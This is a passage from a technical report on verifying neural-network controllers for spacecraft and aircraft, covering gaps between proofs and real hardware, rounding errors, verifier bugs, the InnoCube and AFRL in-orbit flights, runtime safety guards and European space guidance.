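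They applied it to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each has six layers of 45 ReLUs. The envelope came from an earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues. With the other aircraft in level flight, the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, each in about 20 minutes. The other six failed. In one case, a network advised a descent just after a climb advisory, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The tool mapped every failing part of the input space, finding about 5,000 to 49,000 regions per network in roughly four to five and a half hours each.

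The two successes are limited because the analysis left out the advisory that tells the pilot no action is needed, and even these two networks had counterexamples when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. In a separate test, a controller that steered an airship through random winds performed very well on average, but unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its input space.

The method requires someone to have proved an envelope for the vehicle. This takes substantial work, but only once per model of the physics. If the envelope is stricter than necessary, a network can also break the rule without being dangerous. When Teuber and colleagues looked for further case studies, the bottleneck was instead that few of the available neural controllers are safe for unlimited time.

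## What a proof about the model leaves out

The proofs described so far concern equations of motion and a network evaluated with exact arithmetic. A real satellite or robot has imperfect thrusters, sensors and processors, so a proof applies to it only where the proof's assumptions hold. Most of these assumptions can fail in ways that are detectable in recorded data, and engineers can often relax them with some loss of precision.

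### Motion between control steps

A discrete-time proof checks the state only at control steps, so it can miss a crash between them. For example, two braking cars can collide during a step even though the gap between them is 10 centimetres at both its start and its end. Recording the state more often than the controller acts would reveal such a collision in a simulator or on a test track.

The simplest remedy is a safety margin. If the speed never exceeds $v_{\max}$ and the steps are $h$ seconds apart, every moment is within $h/2$ seconds of a control step, so the machine is never more than $v_{\max}h/2$ from a position the proof covers. A spacecraft docking at up to 0.21 m/s with one command per second needs a margin of 0.105 metres. The cars, at up to 5 m/s with steps of 0.1 seconds, need 0.25 metres. A check with this margin would have flagged their 0.1-metre gap.

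Continuous-time tools enclose the motion itself, but their bounds get looser when commands are more frequent. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) measures this effect for an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and steers by a wing-mounted camera. With one command per second, the method verified that the aircraft would stay on the runway from 90% of the state space. The share fell to 76% with 10 commands per second and to zero with 100. More frequent commands usually improve control, but they also mean more steps in the same time, and each step adds over-approximation.

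They then treated the steering command as changing continuously. In each of 16,384 cells of the state space, they replaced the network with a linear formula plus an error band, and the verified share rose to 84%. This result holds only if the network's output stays within the bands. Two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, could not determine whether it does in about 80% of the cells, and they found outputs outside the band in a few others. Widening the bands by 10% lowered the verified share only to 83%, but both figures remain estimates until a verifier resolves the undecided cells. Real controllers also run at slightly irregular intervals, which neither version of the analysis covers.

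### Physics that differs from the model

A thruster may deliver a little more or less than the commanded thrust. The engineer can allow for this with a bounded disturbance, like Gupta and Hwang's error term, but this widens the set of possible states.

Suppose that in the approach example, with distances in metres and steps of one second, each step can change the speed by up to 0.05 m/s more or less than the model predicts. If nothing corrects these errors, the speed can be off by $0.05t$ after $t$ steps, and the position after $N$ steps by

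$$0.05\,\big(0 + 1 + \dots + (N-1)\big) = 0.025\,N(N-1).$$

The possible position error grows roughly with the square of the horizon. Controller A corrects part of this error by braking harder when the craft is moving too fast or is too close. The table gives the possible position error in metres for each case and the smallest distance to the wall under controller A.

| Steps | Error without correction | Error under controller A | Lowest distance under A |
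|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.54 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 6.00 | 0.42 | −0.01 |

Under controller A, the error never exceeds 0.5 metres, but the craft creeps towards the wall and, in the worst case, hits it at step 16. The earlier proof that the craft never hits the wall under A holds for the exact model, but not once the model includes this disturbance. The worst case is a steady push in one direction, which a leaking thruster could produce. A controller that aims for a point one metre short of the wall, $u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(v - 0.1(d-1))$, keeps the craft more than half a metre from the wall under the same disturbance.

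The engineer can check the bound by comparing each measured state with the model's prediction from the previous state. If they differ by more than 0.05 m/s, after allowing for sensor error, the proof does not cover that run. The engineer can set the bound from earlier measurements of this kind, but those cover only the conditions in which they were taken. InnoCube's reaction wheels, for instance, behaved in orbit in a way its simulator had not modelled.

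### Wrong and late measurements

The controller acts on an estimate of the state, and an error in the estimate can do as much harm as a faulty thruster. If controller A's sensor reads half a metre too far, the craft follows the run in the table exactly and hits the wall at step 16. DART's navigation software was off by 130 metres at impact.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) adds a bounded error to each estimated variable and looks for the worst sequence of errors. The method works backwards from the unsafe states. At each point on a grid of states, it computes the smallest safety margin that the errors could produce within the horizon. A state with a positive margin is safe. The grid also introduces numerical error.

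The researchers applied the method to a taxiing aircraft that estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images. The aircraft starts on the centreline and must stay within 10 metres of it for 20 seconds. They took the error bounds from test images made in a flight simulator. The aircraft was safe with bounds that covered 99.68% of the observed errors. With bounds that covered 99.7%, the same controller could leave the runway, although controllers with other settings could not.

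About one image in 300 produces an error outside the 99.68% bounds. If errors were independent and the aircraft used one image per second, about 6% of 20-second runs would contain at least one such error, and the proof would not cover those runs. A single large error need not cause an accident, because the proof assumes the worst permitted error at every moment. Images from a real runway could also produce larger errors than the simulator's images did.

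Some errors grow over time. For example, a lunar rover tracks its own movement by camera, and in the dark its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second along each axis. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses energy. Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state. They also tested a conventional version of the rover's controller with 10,000 random runs from every grid point, but the tests missed many of the unsafe states that their method found.

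A late measurement is wrong because the craft has moved since the sensor took it. In the docking benchmark, a delay of half a second at 0.2 m/s makes the measured distance wrong by 0.1 metres, and full thrust can change the speed by 0.04 m/s in that time. The engineer can add these amounts to the error bound. Including the earlier state in the model is more precise, but a delay of one step then doubles the number of variables.

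Delay can also prevent a craft from arriving. Suppose controller A receives each measurement one step late, and the craft starts at $d = 3.5$, $v = 1$. The craft coasts for one step, then brakes by 0.65 based on its starting state. At the next step it brakes by another 0.75, because the delayed measurement still shows a speed of 1. It brakes by a final 0.2, which leaves it backing away from the wall at 0.6 m/s. It never returns, because A can only reduce the closing speed. Timestamps on the measurements show whether the real delay stays within the assumed limit.

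### Cameras in the loop

A verifier needs a set of inputs, and no formula describes every image that a camera on a runway could take. Following an earlier team, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network trained to generate runway images. This network produces an image from the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variation in the scene. It and the controller together form a single network with four inputs. To keep the combined network small, the earlier team had reduced the images from 200 by 360 colour pixels to 8 by 16 grey ones.

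A proof about the combined network covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator was trained only on images of a dry runway, it may never produce a wet one. An engineer can look for such gaps by giving the controller real images from known positions and checking whether its commands fall within the range that the verifier computed for those positions. Because this tests only a sample of images, it provides statistical evidence, not a guarantee, that the proof applies to the real camera.

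Another approach is to take real images and verify the network's output under small changes to them. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues did this in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* for a Boeing network with about two million adjustable numbers. The network finds 16 points on a runway, and other software uses them to calculate the position and orientation of a landing aircraft. The property to be verified was that none of the 16 detected points would move when the image changed slightly.

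For 20 images, the verifier proved this for independent changes of up to $10^{-8}$ in every pixel. At $10^{-3}$, it found violations for eight images and timed out on the other 12. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of $10^{-8}$ is about 400,000 times smaller than one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image. The network was more robust to uniform changes, passing for 16 of the 20 images when the brightness of the whole image changed by up to 0.05. These proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of 20 images, not the aircraft's motion during a landing.

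### Rounding and reduced precision

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to $2^{24}$ rounds back to $2^{24}$, so subtracting $2^{24}$ then leaves 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make a network violate a property that a verifier has proved. They used the verifier MIPVerify on image classifiers. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no change within a small limit would alter the network's answer, then searched within that limit for an image that the network would classify differently when run. They tried 64 images with each of five standard software routines, and the search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.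 It succeeded in 32 of 64 cases with a faster routine that makes larger rounding errors, and in 8 of 64 with the most reliable routine.

These images were on the edge of failure by design. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for the same problem in more ordinary conditions, using a certifier that worked in exact arithmetic and had been formally verified. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for image changes of about two millionths or less, and none at the sizes people normally test. But after Murray deliberately changed one network's weights, with little effect on its accuracy, 24 of 9,549 certified images had a counterexample at the normal size.

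Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently depending on the precision or order of the calculations. Every verifier they tested wrongly approved at least one. An operator who trains the network in-house has less reason to worry about such tampering than one who buys it.

The main remedy is sound rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's calculations, but the bounds must also allow for rounding in the deployed network. According to Szász and colleagues, bounds computed this way are reliable if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed network. Matching these is easier on a simple microcontroller, which repeats the same sequence of instructions, than on a graphics processor, where the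 order can vary from run to run.

Murray instead bounds how far rounding can move the network's output and requires that much extra margin. With 32-bit arithmetic, this method kept at least 98% of the results it got with exact arithmetic on four image networks and 77% on a fifth, and with 64-bit arithmetic it kept all of them.

Small processors often need even coarser numbers, so engineers quantise the network, which means rounding its weights and intermediate results to a few bits. If controller A stores its weight of 0.1 as a multiple of 1/4, the weight becomes 0, and the craft stops after the first step and never reaches its goal. With multiples of 1/128, the weight becomes 0.1016, and the craft behaves almost as before. The effect is harder to predict for larger networks. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) notes that no bound on quantisation error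 applies to networks in general.

More bits do not always make a network safer. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) found that some properties of small classifiers held only at very low precision and others only at higher precision, so the engineer has to verify the quantised network itself. Integer arithmetic helps because the order of additions no longer matters, provided that no sum overflows. But *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that checking such networks bit by bit is PSPACE-hard, which most experts believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems.

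For a controller with few inputs, the engineer can skip the analysis. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, round the inputs to a grid before they reach the network, which leaves finitely many combinations. The engineer can then run the deployed program on every combination, so the results include the program's own rounding errors. In the approach example, steps of 0.01 for distances from 0 to 5 and speeds from 0 to 1 give 50,601 combinations. Six inputs with 100 values each give a trillion, which would take about 12 days at a million evaluations per second.

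### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a large program written for speed, and more than half the tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer. Engineers could try to prove the verifier itself correct. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) proved the correctness of a model of the part of one tool that divides up the input space, and also proved that this part always finishes. But according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), directly verifying a whole mature verifier would be nearly infeasible.

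The more practical option is a proof that a small, separate program can check. For the earlier query, such a proof shows that controller A cannot produce a next speed of at least 0.6. When the ReLU is active, $v' = d/10$. Multiplying the constraint $d \le 5$ by 1/10 gives $v' \le 1/2$, which contradicts $v' \ge 3/5$. When the ReLU is inactive, $v' = v$ and $v \le d/10$, so the same multiplier gives the same contradiction. The proof consists of the two cases and their multipliers, and anyone can check it with exact fractions without knowing how the verifier found it. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) develops this kind of proof for whole networks.

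The verifier Marabou already produces such proofs. Its built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic, but other researchers wrote one that calculates exactly, in a language called Imandra. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the exact arithmetic makes checking slower. The proofs can also be very long. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues removed unnecessary steps, shortening the proofs by 37–82% and cutting checking time by 30–88%. Their best method added 7–20% to the verifier's running time.

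A checked proof rules out a mistake in the verifier's reasoning. It does not help if the query describes the wrong network.

### Errors in the code that runs the network

Verifiers usually read the network from a file in a standard exchange format, while the satellite or robot runs a separate program. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the implementation gap. Converting a network to the exchange format is still largely manual, and the format does not specify the order of operations. Other code prepares the network's inputs, for instance by dividing distances by 100. If this code uses the wrong units, a robot can steer into a wall even though its network satisfies the property.

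Conversion errors have caused serious accidents in conventional software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) cites the loss of a 370-million-dollar rocket and shows that a correct formula can also lose a basic property when it is implemented in code. The activation function softsign, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 to a slightly larger number.

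General software verifiers can analyse the program itself, including its rounding and use of memory. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 examples, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The tools have improved since 2018, though not steadily.

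In 2026, AI-written proofs reduced the work of verifying code because people mainly had to check what a proof establishes. Murray did this after using Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop machine-checked proofs of the rounding method. However, the Python program that applies Murray's method remains unverified, so it has the same gap between theory and code.

Until proofs cover the flight software, engineers can run the deployed program and the verified network on the same recorded inputs and compare the commands. Large differences usually come from a mistake in the conversion or the units. Small differences show the typical size of the rounding error, but the error may be larger on other inputs.

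### Whether model error outweighs the value of a proof

Critics argue that errors in the model matter more than anything a proof can rule out. A proof that assumed accurate navigation would not have saved DART. If the engineer widens the bounds enough to cover every plausible error, the proof may fail, as it did for controller A. The time spent on a proof could instead go into testing the hardware, which is subject to physical effects that nobody thought to model. A proof may also give managers more confidence than its assumptions justify.

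Defenders reply that a proof makes its assumptions explicit, so engineers can test them. Simulators rely on many of the same assumptions, often unlisted, so the same criticism applies to clean simulation results. With a stated bound, the hardware team also knows what to measure. A few hundred steps on a test stand can show whether speed errors commonly exceed 0.05 m/s per step, but they provide little evidence about whether the controller has a rare failure.

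An attempted proof can also uncover faults unrelated to model error. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports an attempt to prove that the collision-avoidance networks keep aircraft apart when pilots follow their advice. The analysis assumed perfect sensors and manoeuvres, and still found many near mid-air collisions. The researchers confirmed these with the original networks, so rounding the inputs for the analysis did not cause them.

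The defenders' reply is strongest when the model includes a bounded error for every state variable. An unmodelled effect then shows up as a difference between prediction and measurement, even if nobody knows its cause. But the effect has to occur during testing, and a vacuum chamber or an air-bearing table cannot reproduce everything that happens in orbit.

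## What the first neural controllers in orbit relied on

At least two teams have used a neural network to control a satellite's orientation in orbit, and neither has reported a formal proof about it. Djebko and colleagues, whose network first reoriented InnoCube on 30 October 2025, call for research on formal verification but describe none of their own. The US Air Force Research Laboratory announced the other flight on 28 July 2026 in *AFRL demonstrates neural network control of satellite bus in orbit* (2026), which describes simulation and laboratory tests but no proof. An unpublished proof may exist, but on the public record both teams relied on testing. Both satellites also carried a runtime guard, separate software that watches the controller and overrides it or shuts it off at preset limits.

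### How the InnoCube network learned

The InnoCube team trained its network entirely on the ground. The last round of training alone covered a billion simulated commands, or about 32 years of flight at one command per second. The simulator varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15%, started it turning at up to 5 degrees per second about each axis, and added errors to the sensor readings. To make the errors realistic, the team put a ground copy of the satellite in a vacuum chamber, recorded its gyroscope and magnetometer readings as it warmed up, and increased the measured noise by 20%.

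The network receives 39 numbers, including the current and previous orientation error, rotation rates, wheel speeds and magnetic field. Three hidden layers of 64 neurons turn them into three torques. The network has about 11,000 adjustable parameters, slightly fewer than one ACAS Xu network, and the onboard computer evaluates it in 38 milliseconds.

A network of this size is small enough to verify one decision at a time, but two design choices would make that harder. Its activation function, SiLU, multiplies the input by a sigmoid, which rules out tools that support only ReLU. Its 39 inputs include the four linked numbers that describe an orientation, as well as products of wheel speeds and magnetic field readings, so a verifier that varied each one independently could return impossible combinations.

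Checking a whole manoeuvre would be harder still. The attitude-control benchmark has hidden layers of the same size, but its proofs cover 30 commands from a tiny set of starting states. InnoCube's first manoeuvre took 114 commands, and the satellite could have started it from almost any orientation.

### The manoeuvres in orbit

The team had planned for the network to control both the reaction wheels and the magnetorquers, which are electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field. Magnetorquers are weak and need more than half an hour to do their work. That was too long for the early tests, when operators could work only during a radio pass, so the team flew only the part of the network that drives the wheels.

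On 30 October, the network turned the satellite by about 149 degrees and brought all three axes within 1 degree of the target in 114 seconds. The error stayed below 1 degree for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording. The operators had restricted the wheels to lower speeds and torques than the network had trained with.

The team then retrained the network with the new restrictions. On 17 December the retrained version performed seven manoeuvres in a row, a turn of about 27 degrees followed by six identical turns of 120 degrees. The table shows how many seconds it took to settle within 1 degree of the target, in orbit and in a simulation of the same manoeuvres.

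| Manoeuvre | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In orbit | 44 | 92 | 66 | 44 | 96 | 74 | 44 |
| In simulation | 14 | 38 | 38 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 36 |

On average, the six identical turns took nearly twice as long in orbit as in simulation, and their times varied far more. Even if a verifier had correctly proved that the simulated satellite always completes this turn within 60 seconds, the real satellite would have missed that deadline in four of the six turns.

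Two days earlier, the network had completed six turns from different orientations in 52 to 124 seconds each. The retrained network settled within 1 degree in all 15 manoeuvres that Djebko and colleagues report, including two single manoeuvres from earlier that month. Even if these were independent random trials, 15 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 18%.

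The accuracy figures also leave out errors in the orientation estimate itself. InnoCube has no star tracker to check its gyroscope-based estimate, and the team measured the error against that same estimate. If the gyroscope had a leftover bias of 0.1 degrees per second, a typical value for one axis in the simulation, the true orientation would drift by 10 degrees in 100 seconds without changing the recorded error. The results therefore show how well the network controls the estimated orientation, which is all the team set out to test.

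### The comparison with the standard controller

InnoCube's standard controller is a short formula that multiplies the orientation error and the rotation rate by fixed constants. It flew the same two lists of manoeuvres. It settled within 1 degree of the target in three of the seven manoeuvres on the first list and two of the six on the second. When the team relaxed the tolerance to 1.8 degrees for the first list and 2 degrees for the second, it settled every time.

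Djebko and colleagues present these figures as context, not as a direct comparison of performance. Engineers had tuned the formula by hand for a mission that needed only 17-degree pointing accuracy, and nobody retuned it after launch. The network had trained for the same 1-degree threshold that the team used to judge the manoeuvres. The formula's commands were also smoother. These flights do not show whether a network would outperform a formula tuned for 1-degree accuracy.

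*World Premiere in Space* (2025), the University of Würzburg's press release about the first manoeuvre, says the test showed that AI can work reliably in safety-critical space missions. The evidence does not support so strong a claim, because a handful of successful turns are weak evidence of reliability and a pointing failure on InnoCube would have done little harm.

### What the simulation lacked

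InnoCube's hardware behaved differently from the simulator in several ways:

- **Dead time.** After the operators switched the wheels on, each wheel ignored commands for a random period of up to about 20 seconds. One wheel could start turning immediately while the other two did nothing.
- **Sticking near zero.** At low speeds a wheel sometimes ignored commands for several seconds and then jumped. This happened twice during a manoeuvre on 8 December, which took 132 seconds to settle.
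- **False speed readings.** On 15 December the measured speed of one wheel jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute (rpm) while the satellite's orientation showed no effect, so the jump was a measurement error.
- **Weaker magnetic compensation.** The satellite is more magnetic than its designers expected, and the simulation assumed that two sets of magnetorquers would cancel the effect. For safety reasons the operators used only one.

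The team had trained the network with compensation errors of up to 25%, which was enough to cover the missing magnetorquers. The training did not include the wheel faults, but the network handled them anyway. The team chose not to add these faults to the simulator and retrain the network, because it wanted to show that the network could adapt without further training.

These faults would have been a serious problem for a proof, because a disturbance bound that allows each wheel a few per cent of error does not cover a wheel that produces no torque for 20 commands in a row. InnoCube began one manoeuvre turning at 6.16 degrees per second, fast enough to turn 123 degrees in those 20 seconds. Engineers who know about the dead time can include it in the model, but the analysis must then cover every combination of delays. If each of the three wheels can start after any whole number of seconds from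 0 to 20, there are $21^3 = 9{,}261$ combinations.

### InnoCube's runtime guard

The team based its guard, called the Safety Cage, on a failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail, trace the consequences and rank them by severity and likelihood. The main danger the team found was a fast spin, which could strain the flexible antennas, disrupt radio contact and reduce the power from the solar panels. Such a spin could result from a faulty controller running the wheels too fast, wrong magnetorquer commands over a long period, or switching off the wheels while they held a lot of angular momentum.

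The guard has two parts. The first clips the network's commands so that no wheel changes speed by more than 100 rpm per second. It also limits the wheel for the satellite's long axis to 700 rpm and the other two to 1,500 rpm. The second is a monitor that runs alongside the controller and compares sensor readings with the limits. If the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, the monitor shuts the controller off. Every experiment had to end after 15 minutes, for safety and to save power.

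A limit on wheel speed also limits how fast the satellite can spin. When a wheel speeds up, the body turns the other way, and conservation of angular momentum gives

$$\omega_{\text{body}} = \frac{I_{\text{wheel}}}{I_{\text{body}}}\;\omega_{\text{wheel}},$$

where $\omega$ is the rotation rate and $I$ the moment of inertia, if everything starts at rest. On the long axis the ratio is $5.68 \times 10^{-5} / 0.00985 = 0.0058$. A wheel speed of 700 rpm therefore turns the satellite at 4 rpm, or 24 degrees per second. The other two axes can reach only 12. Without the limits, a wheel at its rated maximum momentum could spin the satellite about its long axis at 175 degrees per second.

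Clipping is therefore enough to keep rotation about two of the axes below 20 degrees per second, but the long axis also needs the monitor. The monitor has to act quickly because the highest permitted torque changes the rotation rate about the long axis by 3.5 degrees per second every second. In its final training, the network lost reward for turning faster than 10 degrees per second, and a malfunction could raise the rate from there to the shutdown limit in about three commands.

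After a shutdown, the satellite sends no commands to the wheels or magnetorquers, later switches the wheels off, and waits for the operators. This is safe for InnoCube because the solar panels on its four long sides generate more power than it uses even while tumbling, and because there is nothing nearby for it to hit.

The guard never shut the controller down during the experiments. The network evidently stayed within the limits, but the flights provide no evidence of how well the shutdown works after a real fault.

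### Why a guard needs a verified fallback

Idling would be dangerous during docking. A craft 5 metres from its target and closing at 0.2 m/s will hit it 25 seconds after its controller shuts down. The guard has to hand over to a fallback that brakes or steers away, and do so early enough for the fallback to prevent a collision.

In the approach example, controller B starts at a distance of 3.5 with a speed of 1 and hits the wall at step 4. Suppose a guard takes over as soon as the distance falls below 1. That first happens at step 3, when the distance is 0.5 and the speed is 0.75, and the next distance will be −0.25 however hard the craft brakes. A fixed limit on distance fails here because the craft's stopping distance depends on its speed.

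A better guard works backwards from what the fallback can do. Let the fallback reduce the speed by 0.5 per step until the craft stops. The distance it needs from speed $v$ is

$$S(v) = v + S(v - 0.5) \ \text{ for } v > 0, \qquad S(v) = 0 \ \text{ for } v \le 0,$$

so $S(1) = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. Before each command, the guard computes the next state. If the next distance is greater than the stopping distance at the next speed, the guard lets the command through. Otherwise it applies the fallback for that step. With this guard, controller B stops short of the wall:

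| Step | Distance | Speed | Braking by B | Braking by the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | | |

We can prove by induction that the craft never hits the wall. Every permitted start leaves enough room to stop, because the nearest is at 3.5 and the fastest craft needs only 1.5. Suppose the craft has enough room to stop, so that $d > S(v)$. If the guard lets the controller's command through, it has already checked that there will be enough room afterwards. If the fallback brakes instead, the distance after one step is $d - v$, which is greater than $S(v) - v = S(v - 0.5)$, the stopping distance at the new speed.

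This argument holds for any controller, even one with a million neurons or a bug in its code. Engineers who cannot verify a large network may still be able to verify a simple fallback controller and the rule for switching to it.

The proof assumes that the fallback works. If the brakes don't respond to the guard's first command at step 1, the craft continues at full speed to a distance of 1.5, then brakes to 0.5 and then to 0, where it touches the wall. The guard would have to allow an extra distance of $v$ for every step of possible delay. In the docking benchmark, full thrust stops a craft moving at 0.2 m/s in 0.24 metres. If the thrusters had the same 20-second dead time as InnoCube's wheels, the guard would have to intervene 4.24 metres away.

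A guard also depends on its sensors. One that used DART's faulty position estimate would not have triggered braking. A sensor error can also cause a needless shutdown. If InnoCube's long-axis wheel had been turning at 550 rpm when its reading jumped by 185 rpm, the monitor would have registered 735 rpm, above the limit of 700.

Finally, a guard of this kind prevents crashes but does not get the craft to its destination. If a craft starts at rest under controller A or B and stays there, the guard would not intervene. A mission also fails if the guard has to stop every approach.

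Verifying the network covers some of these gaps, because a reach-avoid proof also shows that the system reaches its target, and counterexamples turn up before launch. But the proof holds only if the network, code and model match what flies, whereas a guard can still catch a fault in the flight software or a bit flipped by radiation. Where a safe fallback exists, it makes sense to verify the fallback and the switching rule first, because they are simpler, and then check how often they would be needed.

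### The Air Force flight

The Air Force Research Laboratory trained its network with reinforcement learning and sent it to a CubeSat (a small satellite of standard dimensions) already in orbit. Within a single orbit and without human help, the network turned the satellite to its objective while avoiding hazardous conditions. The laboratory's announcement gives no accuracy, settling time, network size or number of manoeuvres, so nobody can compare the result with InnoCube's.

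The satellite also carried two kinds of safeguard. Watchdogs detect when the network is approaching an unverified situation and can switch to a backup system. Guardrails monitor the satellite's state and the network's outputs, and intervene near preset safety boundaries. The laboratory has worked on such systems for years. One of its researchers, Kerianne Hobbs, was the lead author of a 2023 introduction to the subject, according to Air Force Materiel Command.

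On this flight, however, both systems ran only in "shadow mode", meaning they worked out how they would respond to the network's behaviour but could not change anything. The laboratory describes them as a way to ensure mission safety, but they could do that only on later missions. There is no public information on whether the satellite had other, conventional protection.

Shadow mode is still a reasonable way to introduce a guard. A guard that intervenes needlessly can ruin a manoeuvre or waste propellant, and a trial in which it has no control of the spacecraft reveals false alarms at no risk. Such a trial reveals little about missed dangers unless something dangerous happens during the flight. The laboratory has not published how often either system would have intervened.

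Companies have made claims about other flights. Defence Connect's *Shield AI demonstrates Hivemind autonomy in orbit aboard NOVI satellite* reports that the defence company Shield AI and its partner Sedaro ran Shield AI's Hivemind software on a satellite in low Earth orbit and demonstrated "trusted autonomous satellite operations". SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) uses the word "validate" in its headline. Autonomous operations can mean anything from planning observations to firing thrusters, so these claims do not establish that a neural network steered the satellite. They also do not establish what evidence of safety the companies had.

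### What the European space handbook asks for

InnoCube's guard follows a design from ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024). The European Space Agency, national agencies and industry agree on common standards through ECSS. The handbook offers guidelines, not binding requirements. ECSS notes that space agencies have no finished standards for AI, so each project has to define its own.

The requirements on a project depend on how much harm a failure could cause. Software is in category A, the most critical, if its failure could be catastrophic and nothing else would prevent the harm. Loss of life and loss of the whole system both count as catastrophic. If a separate software fallback would prevent the harm, the main software is in category B and the fallback is in category A. If the worst outcome would be loss of the mission, a fallback moves the main software from category B to C, and the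 fallback itself is in category B.

The handbook does not apply to category A. ECSS treats a collision during a rendezvous as catastrophic, so under this guidance a neural network could fly the approach only with a fallback that meets stricter standards than the network. ECSS also warns against using a second learned model as protection ("Do not mitigate ML with more ML"). The two models could fail for the same reason. The Air Force's "AI watchdog system" could be a system that watches an AI or one that contains an AI, and only the second would conflict with this rule.

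ECSS recommends at least a failure modes and effects analysis, followed by a safety cage for the serious failures. Several of its recommendations bear directly on a neural controller:

- The guard and a category B network should share as little hardware as possible, so that one fault does not disable both.
- Engineers should check the transition to the backup, because the system can pass through other unsafe states on the way to a safe one.
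- Training can penalise the network for coming close to the guard's limits, as the InnoCube team did with rotation rates.
- After launch, operators should monitor the network for changes in its inputs or performance. A replacement network should first run in shadow mode while the old one stays in control.

The Air Force trial reversed the roles in the last recommendation. The new network had control, and the guards were in shadow mode.

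In one of the handbook's examples, a spacecraft uses a neural network to estimate its distance from a target. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a motion model with measurements, computes a range of plausible distances. If the network's estimate falls outside that range, the craft can ignore the network or perform an avoidance manoeuvre. These are much better fallbacks for docking than idling. Another example is weaker because the guard switches on only when a distance measurement shows that the target is close. With an error like DART's, it would never have switched on.

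### Whether a formal proof counts as evidence

ECSS accepts formal proof as possible evidence but does not rely on it. The handbook describes using it to bound a network's outputs, show that small input changes have little effect, and check a closed loop under disturbances. A successful proof can rule out certain failures and make extra monitoring software unnecessary. ECSS advises projects to weigh formal proof against a safety cage case by case, since neither is always simpler. For now, it recommends using formal methods "with care" and confirming their results by sampling.

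The reason it gives is that verification becomes difficult beyond academic examples, even for networks with few layers. That is now too pessimistic for single decisions, since three tools settled every ACAS Xu query in the 2026 competition. It is still fair for long closed-loop runs. Sampling also helps catch mistakes in the query.

Reinforcement learning, the method behind both flights, is a larger gap. The handbook has only a short section on it and concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. A European Space Agency project that aims to help extend the handbook covers fault detection in telemetry, camera-based navigation and Earth observation, but not control.

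Aviation is further ahead in writing rules. These rules do not bind satellite operators, but ECSS expects to adapt some of them for space. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, concludes that formal methods can help meet several of EASA's certification objectives for machine learning, which concern a model's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended. The study does not recommend particular methods or tools.

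EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A network that steers a craft by itself for 15 minutes is closer to the agency's next level of autonomy.

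The main industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, is unfinished. ECSS expected it in 2023, and in August 2025 its developers, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The group plans a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, due on 30 June 2027.
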